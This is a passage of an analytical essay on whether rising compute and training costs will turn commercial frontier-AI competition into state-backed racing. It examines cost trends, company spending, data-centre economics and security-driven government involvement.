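# Whether rising training costs will turn commercial AI racing into state-backed racing

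## What would it mean for the AI race to pass from companies to states?

As of late 2026, private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Governments played a far larger part in earlier technologies of similar strategic importance, such as nuclear weapons and space exploration, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats private AI development as a departure from that history. The companies compete closely, in what is commonly called an AI race, and the race costs more each year. One forecast is that the cost will eventually exceed what private funding can cover, governments will pay instead, and countries will replace companies as the competitors.

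### The developers and what they compete for

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the five developers with the most computing power, all American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch also counts developers with fewer resources if their models or technical progress compete globally, including the leading Chinese laboratories. Epoch's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of the most notable: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Between 2023 and early 2026, American developers made every model at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and Chinese models were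 about seven months behind on average.

All of them need compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips that supply it. Training adjusts a model until it performs well. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. The final training run produces the released model and doesn't include the experiments before it. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or carry out work, so its cost grows with use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

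Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which are among the few very large providers known as hyperscalers. The private money behind frontier AI therefore comes from both the developers and the cloud companies they rent from.

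AI companies compete for customers and for the resources they need to build the next model. When Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the prize as an early advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recall a leaked 2023 Google memo about the lack of a "moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stops one laboratory from overtaking another. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

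### Five claims in a chain

Worry about the bill is not new. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, was already reporting in April 2024 that some experts expected costs to become unbearable. A year later Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, asked who would pay if AI's appetite for chips and electricity kept growing. They set out two answers then in circulation: that governments should coordinate national and global resources, and that the private sector might well find the money by itself. The forecast of a race between states goes a good deal further than the first of those answers. It needs five things to be true:

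1. The cost of frontier AI keeps rising steeply.
2. The cost outgrows what private investors will pay.
3. Few developers survive.
4. The survivors turn to the state for money, electrical power or protection.
5. The state that pays takes control, and races other states.

Someone who finds each of these five claims plausible can still reasonably think it unlikely that all five will come true. If each had an 80% chance of coming true given the ones before it (a made-up figure, for illustration), the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

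Each step can hold while the next one fails. For example, costs can keep rising without exceeding what private investors will pay, as long as revenue keeps growing as fast as it has this year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But You and Bye put the two companies' combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Revenue is not profit, though, and Anthropic's figure looks larger than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms. You and Bye also leave open how long the growth can last.

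Suppose investors did lose their nerve. The developers could all respond by spending less, in which case the field would slow down without thinning out. It also seems to cost less to follow the leaders than to lead: China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. (ByteDance and Alibaba have large businesses outside AI to draw on, so the comparison flatters the cheap route somewhat.)

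If the field did shrink, a developer in trouble could sell itself to a richer company instead of turning to the government. Woodward and Rogoyski think a failing laboratory is more likely to take that route. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs already belong to companies with enormous amounts of computing hardware.

The last claim combines two ideas, control and rivalry. A government can pay for AI development without taking control, as India does when it gives domestic AI companies public funding and compute. It can also take control without trying to beat anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a reason to think control would lead to rivalry, which is that other states may fear that a country with a national project would use its AI against their security and prosperity. The paper favors a partnership of several democracies under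 American leadership, on the grounds that this would probably raise fewer concerns about legitimacy.

### Four tests for a state-backed race

"Control" is hard to define when a government can regulate a company, buy from it and own shares in it all at once. It helps to ask who pays for the development, who decides when it starts and stops, who receives the finished model, and whom the developer is trying to beat. In a state-backed race, at least two governments pay for frontier development, direct it and take the results, and each treats the other as the rival.

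The tests about starting and stopping development and about the finished model come from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study whose organisers needed a strict definition of a project under US government leadership. Under that definition, the government must decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, though a private company may carry out the training and make the day-to-day choices. The government must also acquire the final model, but a contractor may keep a copy as long as the government can deploy its own as it sees fit.

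Two hypothetical cases in the study fall just short of qualifying. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can force a halt, but never does, and the company releases the model, so the government has not acquired anything. In the other, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with certain militarily important characteristics, but officials play no part in the training, so the government has not led the development. A combination of the two could qualify, even if the government paid for nothing. One participant in the study's workshop similarly said that a consortium of laboratories under government leadership might need coordination but no public money.

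So who pays needs a separate test. Rivalry between states needs one too, because a government could own a laboratory and use it to improve its hospitals without trying to compete with another country.

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the tests. In the first, a company trains a model with investors' money and sells a defence ministry a licence to run it on classified networks. In the second, a company gives the state 5% of its shares, without voting rights or a board seat. In the third, a country founds a state laboratory, funds it from general taxation, and orders it to reach a certain capability before a named foreign country does.

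| | Company selling to a defence ministry | Company with a passive 5% state shareholder | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Investors and customers, including the ministry | Investors and customers | The state |
| Who decides when development starts and stops? | The company | The company | The state |
| Who receives the finished model? | The company; the ministry may use it on the contract's terms | The company; the state receives dividends, if there are any | The state |
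| Whom is the developer trying to beat? | Other companies | Other companies | A foreign country |

Only the laboratory passes all four tests. The ministry's position is less stable than the table suggests, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems but ruled out two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as being over who sets the limits. In terms of the tests, the Pentagon could use a model and wanted the freedom to deploy it as it saw fit.

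The 5% case also resembles real proposals. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a stake of that size so that citizens could share in the gains. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump floated partial public ownership in June 2026 as a "partnership in this revolution". Neither proposal responds to a shortage of private money, since both are meant to give the public a share of expected gains. Even a passive stake, which gives the state no control, could protect the company. Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or to act against anti-competitive conduct.

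### Security as a rival explanation

States may also step in for reasons unrelated to cost. If officials come to think that frontier AI is dangerous, or that it could decide a war, they have a motive to control it even while private investors are willing to fund it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the same year, argued that security concerns would push the US government to take control step by step, and that a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. Soft nationalisation here means growing government control over private developers through contracts, rules, stakes and powers short of ownership.

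The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could move Washington further along that path, and a shortage of private capital is not among them. The triggers are a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

If cost brings states in, we would expect the developers short of money to be the first to get state backing and to ask for it themselves, and states to provide money before they take control. If security is the reason, we would expect officials to approach the most capable developers, whatever their finances, probably after an alarming incident, and to take control before providing money.

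An episode from June 2026 fits the second pattern well. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July. The trigger was reportedly a way around the safeguards that exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had raised $65 billion from private investors only the month before, so a shortage of money cannot explain the order. The government controlled who could use the models for a few weeks, but it provided no funding and directed no training, so the order did not turn Anthropic into a state project.

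Rivalry between states can also intensify before governments commit any public money. The Cairo Review warns that observers in the United States and China each take the other side's partial controls as evidence of outright militarisation.

High costs can also discourage state involvement. Of the eleven forecasters and policy experts in the workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, three cited national security as a reason to expect a government-led project. One cited cost as a reason not to expect one, because the government would be unlikely to spend enough to compete with the frontier companies. Very few people made these remarks, but they go against the forecast that rising costs will lead to state-backed racing.

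The cost argument is stronger for countries that have no frontier developer. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sketches a joint AI project for middle powers, which governments would have to fund because private capital markets there are too shallow. He accepts that some readers will take the sketch as proof that the project could never work. Woodward and Rogoyski give a reason to want such a project, which is that a state relying on foreign models can lose them in days, as American allies did in June. Governments in these countries would then want their own AI for security, and taxpayers would have to fund it because of the cost.

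Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, in what they call a more speculative part of their argument, that the need to fund training drives developers to publicise how dangerous their models could be. The Cairo Review observes that the more laboratory heads describe AI as something close to a weapon, the stronger they make the case for state authority over it. If both are right, rising costs could also bring in the US government by raising alarm about AI, without any developer asking for public money.

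## How fast is the cost of building frontier AI rising?

The forecast depends first on the claim that the cost of building frontier AI keeps rising steeply. Developers rarely disclose what a model cost to train, so outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this for 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

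### From chip-hours to dollars

The calculation starts with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Cottier and colleagues took the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run from developers' publications when available and estimated the rest. They then priced each chip together with its share of the servers and networking.

A developer still owns its chips when a run ends, so charging the full purchase price to one model would overstate the cost. The researchers amortised the hardware instead: they charged each model only for the value its chips lost during training. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. At the rate of improvement the researchers assumed, a year-old chip is worth about 72% of what it cost. A chip's value falls fastest at the start, at a pace of about 32% a year, which gives this approximation:

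hardware cost of a run ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each (invented numbers). The training run uses 21.6 million chip-hours, and its hardware cost is about $24 million, although the chips cost $300 million to buy. To estimate the additional cost of energy, the researchers multiplied the chip-hours by each chip's typical power draw, added an overhead for cooling and power distribution, and applied the price of electricity. Energy made up 9% of the total cost on average.

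By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing one kind with the other can make training look twenty times cheaper or more expensive than it was.

As a check, the researchers multiplied the same chip-hours by cloud companies' hourly rental price per chip. The resulting estimates were about twice as high on average, which they had expected because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates. But the growth rate hardly changed, which is a good reason to trust the trend more than the cost estimate for any single model.

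A fuller count covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. The researchers did this for only four models because it takes far more work. They assumed that development as a whole uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run. For staff, they counted the contributors named in each model's technical paper and estimated how much of their time the project took and what they earned. On this count, the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 rises from about $40 million to $90 million, and staff make up 29% to 49% of the total cost across the four models if company shares are included in pay. The count still leaves out data-centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

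### The price of a single run

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Extending the trend from GPT-4, they forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They concluded that only a handful of large companies and government institutions could afford to work at that level.

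Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher estimate, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, which is close to the estimated growth in costs. The older estimate covered a longer period and included image and game-playing systems as well as language models, which may explain part of the difference.

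Epoch AI's highest listed estimate of training cost is for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch estimated that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $490 million at a rental price of around $2 an hour. The depreciation method, with electricity added, also gives $490 million. This agreement is only limited support for the estimate, because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

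According to the same list, GPT-3 cost $2 million in 2020, GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023 and Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. Costs grew slightly less than threefold a year over each interval, a rate between the two published ones. Grok 4 also cost much more than the roughly $300 million that the 2024 forecast implied for the most expensive model of mid-2025.

Some developer has probably already trained a billion-dollar model, given how much developers now spend on compute overall, but outsiders can't confirm it. Grok 4 is from mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed models since early 2025.

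Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in cost within a few years. If the cost of the largest run grows from $490 million at 2.4 times a year, it reaches about $39 billion in mid-2030. At 3.5 times a year, it reaches about $257 billion. An earlier median projection from Epoch, which Meyer reported in Fortune in 2024, was $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch called that projection "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", and the two calculations above are too.

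### What whole companies spend

A final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Whoever finances a developer also has to cover the rest of its research compute and the cost of serving customers, so total compute spending is a better measure of the financial burden than the cost of a final run.

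Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, from a higher base. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at a little under $6 billion in 2024. The figure for 2025 was about $16 billion, and the company plans to spend $50 billion in 2026.

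Some of the recent increase reflects higher prices. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributed mostly to demand from these two companies. This rise is hard to reconcile with the depreciation method, which assumes that chips steadily lose value. Anthropic had to buy a lot of capacity at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the company's amended share prospectus, reports that short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute bill, or about half. Anthropic said these contracts cost significantly more than comparable multi-year deals.

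Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply. Its cost per unit of compute could therefore fall, but its total bill probably won't, because it has signed commitments to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised the planned compute total it gave investors by more than 40% between February and July 2026.

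### What one gigawatt costs

The industry measures large data centers by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt is about enough for a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, which combines running costs with purchase costs spread over each asset's useful life. The rest covers networking equipment, the building and its cooling, electrical substations, fibre links, land, taxes, maintenance, staff, water and electricity. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about power prices and usage, electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year. Doubling the price of power would add little compared with the cost of the chips, though obtaining enough power is a separate problem.

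In a separate breakdown, summarised in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the investment firm Bernstein attributes close to a third of the spending to mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers and backup power. Its figures imply a total somewhat above $30 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly $32 billion per gigawatt.

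Spread over time, a gigawatt costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. Epoch AI calculates that this would be about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment stayed useful for three years, and $7 billion if it stayed useful for seven.

Private companies now pay for the largest AI supercomputers. In June 2022, the most expensive one in Epoch AI's records belonged to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Three years later, the most expensive was xAI's Colossus, with more than $7 billion of hardware.

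### Extending the line to 2030

The table assumes that one leading developer has an annual compute bill of $40 billion in 2026. It shows how the bill would rise if it grew fourfold each year, as Anthropic's has, or if it only doubled. The shares of GDP assume that the US economy stays at roughly $33 trillion, the size implied by Epoch AI's statement that $1 trillion is about 3% of US GDP.

| Year | Bill growing fourfold | Share of US GDP | Bill doubling | Share of US GDP |
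|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | 0.1% | $40 billion | 0.1% |
| 2027 | $160 billion | 0.5% | $80 billion | 0.2% |
| 2028 | $640 billion | 1.9% | $160 billion | 0.5% |
| 2029 | $2.6 trillion | 8% | $320 billion | 1.0% |
| 2030 | $10.2 trillion | 31% | $640 billion | 1.9% |

If spending grows fourfold a year, by 2030 a single company would spend more on compute than the US federal government spends on everything, roughly $7 trillion a year. A year later, the company's spending would exceed today's US GDP. Even OpenAI's slower growth of threefold a year, starting from $50 billion, would still lead to about $4 trillion in 2030.

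The trouble would start well before then, because somebody has to build the data centres before a developer can rent them. Going from $40 billion to $160 billion in 2027 means renting an extra $120 billion of capacity. At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, that is about 14 gigawatts, which would cost more than $500 billion to build. The next step, to $640 billion in 2028, would need over $2 trillion of new construction for one customer. By comparison, Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. The cloud companies' profit margins would lower these construction figures somewhat, since part of the rent wouldn't go towards capacity. A gigawatt-scale site also takes about two years to build, so capacity for late 2028 has to be under construction soon.

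Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow this quickly because they started small and could take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the working total at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies begin with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. They hold about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even with chips improving. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

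That condition is the main way the steep path could still be affordable. If AI made the economy grow several times faster, a bill of $10 trillion would be a smaller share of a larger economy. But the growth would have to arrive by about 2028, when the construction bill exceeds anything the industry has financed so far. The doubling path doesn't require such growth. Its 2030 bill of $640 billion is enormous for one company, but as a share of GDP it is smaller than what the AI industry as a whole already invests.

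On the steep path, where the cost grows fourfold a year, a government with ten times as much money as private investors could keep paying for only about 20 months longer. On the doubling path, the same advantage would last more than three years, but it's less clear that private investors would need replacing before 2030. The forecast that governments will take over once private money runs out is therefore most plausible between these two paths, where the cost grows too quickly for companies but slowly enough that a state could pay it for several years.

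### What could bend the curve

Better chips are the most dependable way to limit rising costs. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a developer that froze its annual spending in 2026 could still buy nearly five times as much compute in 2030. Progress has been uneven, though. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cheaper compute hasn't reduced spending so far, because developers have put the savings and additional money into training larger models. For spending to level off, developers or their investors would have to decide that a bigger model is no longer worth the money.

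Memory is pushing costs up. AI chips need large amounts of fast, specialised memory beside the processor, and Epoch AI found that memory's share of their component cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. When memory is scarce, each chip costs more and manufacturers can make fewer of them, so a developer's bill may keep rising while its compute grows more slowly. Public money wouldn't solve this quickly, because a government that entered the market during a shortage would bid for the same components as the companies and could raise prices for everyone until suppliers built more factories.

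The supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than it did just after ChatGPT appeared. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Capital spending by the hyperscalers has been growing about 70% a year. If a developer's $40 billion bill grew at that rate, it would reach about $330 billion in 2030, which is close to 1% of today's US GDP and roughly half what it would reach if it doubled every year.

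The length of training runs may also reach a limit soon. Since 2020, developers have trained their largest language models for about 1.4 times as long each year as the year before, which lets them get more out of the same chips. But chips and training methods improve during a very long run, so a competitor that starts later with better ones can finish sooner with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that length around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029.

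Developers could respond by letting training compute grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, which would also slow the rise in the cost of each run. Or they could keep up the pace by using more chips at once. The amortised cost of the run would then be much the same, since twice the chips for half the time gives the same number of chip-hours. But the developer, or the cloud company it rents from, would have to buy far more hardware before training could begin.

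## What does the computing money buy, now that less of it goes to pretraining?

A developer whose customers cover its compute bill doesn't need a government's money, however large the bill becomes. The forecast therefore depends on both how much developers spend on compute and what they use it for. Serving paying customers brings in revenue almost immediately, while research may earn nothing for a year, or ever.

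Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how this began to change. In late 2024, employees at leading companies told reporters that pretraining models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains, possibly because high-quality text was running short. OpenAI had just announced o1, which did better on a difficult mathematics test after more reinforcement learning, and also when it had more compute to reason with before answering. Developers still pretrain large models, but they now divide the computing budget between pretraining and several other uses.

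### Four uses of the same chips

Pretraining uses chips efficiently. The text already exists, so a model can practise predicting every word of a passage at once, and thousands of chips can stay busy for months.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own training data. For each task, such as fixing a bug in a program, it makes many attempts, and a test or another model scores them. Generating the attempts is inference, the same process the model runs when it answers a customer. This is slow because the model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token.

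Denain and Wu express the difference as utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that goes into useful work. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives only 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. A rented chip costs the same per hour whatever its utilisation, so at the midpoints of these ranges, the same amount of arithmetic costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, or more than four times as much on the appendix's figures. Comparing the two by counting arithmetic operations therefore underestimates how much money goes to reinforcement learning.

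The leading developers don't regularly publish how much reinforcement learning they do, so its growth is hard to measure, but hardware offers an indirect sign. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference, which AI agents need for long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can use that capacity, but so can serving customers. The estimate also covers only what the chips can do.

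Experiments are the third use. Before a final run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, train models that they never release, and generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. In one method Ord describes, a reasoning model attempts many proofs and computer programs, the developer keeps the ones that pass a check, and the next model pretrains on them. He notes that the indexed web still holds about thirty times as much unused text as a GPT-4-level model trains on, so he thinks the shortage is of high-quality text.

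The fourth use is inference for customers. A rough formula in Ord's appendix shows when it overtakes pretraining:

total compute ≈ (parameters × training tokens) + later training + (parameters × answers × tokens per answer)

The number of parameters appears in both the first and last terms, so serving customers costs more than pretraining once the model has written more tokens than it trained on. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord assumes ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer, so serving overtakes pretraining after ten billion answers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. They would pass that total if each received ten answers.

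### The small share that goes to final runs

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but one company's figure for one year may not be typical. Denain and Wu were able to check it against MiniMax and Z.ai after both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The companies had to disclose what they spent on research compute and had published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate what the final runs cost.

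The researchers matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for research some months before a release. They then estimated the computation used to train each model and converted it into chip-hours, using the utilisation rates above. They priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00 and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different rates and prices to see how much the result varied.

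Final training runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI. These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's disclosure covers the compute it bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

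Three companies are too few to explain why the shares differ, for instance by testing whether a follower can skip experiments that the leader has already paid for. But the companies differ greatly in size and business, and final runs took a minority of the money at all three. The pretraining of released models took less still, because a final run also includes reinforcement learning. (Some of the remaining money paid for pretraining too, in small experimental runs.)

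Research is easier to trim than a single enormous training run. A developer short of cash can drop its least promising experiments one at a time, whereas half of a pretraining run is worth very little. But a developer that cuts experiments risks falling behind competitors that are still running theirs.

### Research still takes more than customers do

Company accounts best show how spending is divided between research and serving customers. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures from listing documents and press reports. For the first half of 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the total from Anthropic's share prospectus, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the cost of serving customers. The research figure in the last row is the difference between the two, so it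 may include some other internal uses.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6.5 billion | about $2.4 billion | 27% |

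The fall in the last two rows is surprising, because Anthropic's first-half revenue was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. But the cost of serving customers rose only 135%, so Anthropic earned far more from each dollar of inference and had much more to spend on research. The 2025 figures come from press reports of the company's projections, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Kahn also puts Anthropic's research compute for the half-year at $9.7 billion, but that is more than its entire compute expense, so the figure probably includes salaries and other research costs.

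OpenAI's accounts suggest a similar pattern. According to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news report on documents OpenAI gave its shareholders, the company spent $3.5 billion on serving customers in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on inference, and $8.6 billion on research and development, which includes more than compute.

Sales through cloud platforms complicate comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and pays for the compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, until 2026 OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and paid for none of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that including the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers would raise OpenAI's compute total by about 25%. OpenAI's own compute spending in 2025 therefore leaves out some of the paid use of its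 models.

Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate. Researchers now use AI agents to write code and run experiments, which consumes inference that no customer pays for. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development during one week in July.

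This use can't keep doubling every month for long, but it is central to Anthropic's plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A developer that believes this will keep putting whatever it earns, and probably more, into research.

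### Ten billion dollars, spent two ways

Who pays for compute depends less on whether it is used for training or inference than on whether it is self-funding or speculative. Customers pay for self-funding compute as they use it, while a developer pays for speculative compute before it knows whether the result will sell. If one developer spends $10 billion in a year on a single pretraining run and another spends the same amount on serving customers, the first is buying speculative compute and the second self-funding compute.

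The second developer's income depends on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. With a cost of $10 billion:

revenue = $10 billion ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Actual margins at OpenAI and Anthropic give a range. OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 85% in the first half of the year, the figure Palazzolo highlights in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. In the example, all direct costs count as compute.

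| | One pretraining run | Serving customers at a 39% margin | Serving customers at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue that year | None | $16.4 billion | $66.7 billion |
| Left after the compute bill | −$10 billion | $6.4 billion | $56.7 billion |

The $10 billion for the pretraining run has to come from investors, lenders or the profits of earlier models. The serving business may need a loan to cover its costs until customers pay, about $1.7 billion if they pay two months late. After that, customers' payments fund the business.

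The gross margin also shows how far revenue can fall before serving customers costs more than it brings in. If the business can't cut its $10 billion of compute spending, that limit is 39% in the first case and 85% in the second.

The two kinds of spending depend on each other, because customers would move to a competitor if a developer stopped releasing new models, and a new model earns nothing without customers. To recover the $10 billion run from gross profit, a developer has to sell $25.6 billion of AI services at a 39% margin or $11.8 billion at an 85% margin. It must also pay for the experiments around the run. If the final run took the same share of research compute as MiniMax's did, the whole programme would cost $44 billion, and at OpenAI's 2024 share it would cost $104 billion. Those shares probably wouldn't hold for such a large run, but they show how easily research costs can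 exceed the profits of even a healthy business.

Anthropic's customers now pay for its research as well as their own use, while OpenAI depends on outside money for much of its spending. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, and that its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute expense, including compute for research. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion for 2026.

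Anthropic's margin may make its finances look stronger than they are. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Anthropic's investors and suppliers, sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and those sales bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't reveal what it pays each of the three or how much revenue each one brings in. Competition could also shrink the margin. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

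### When growth in inference helps private funding

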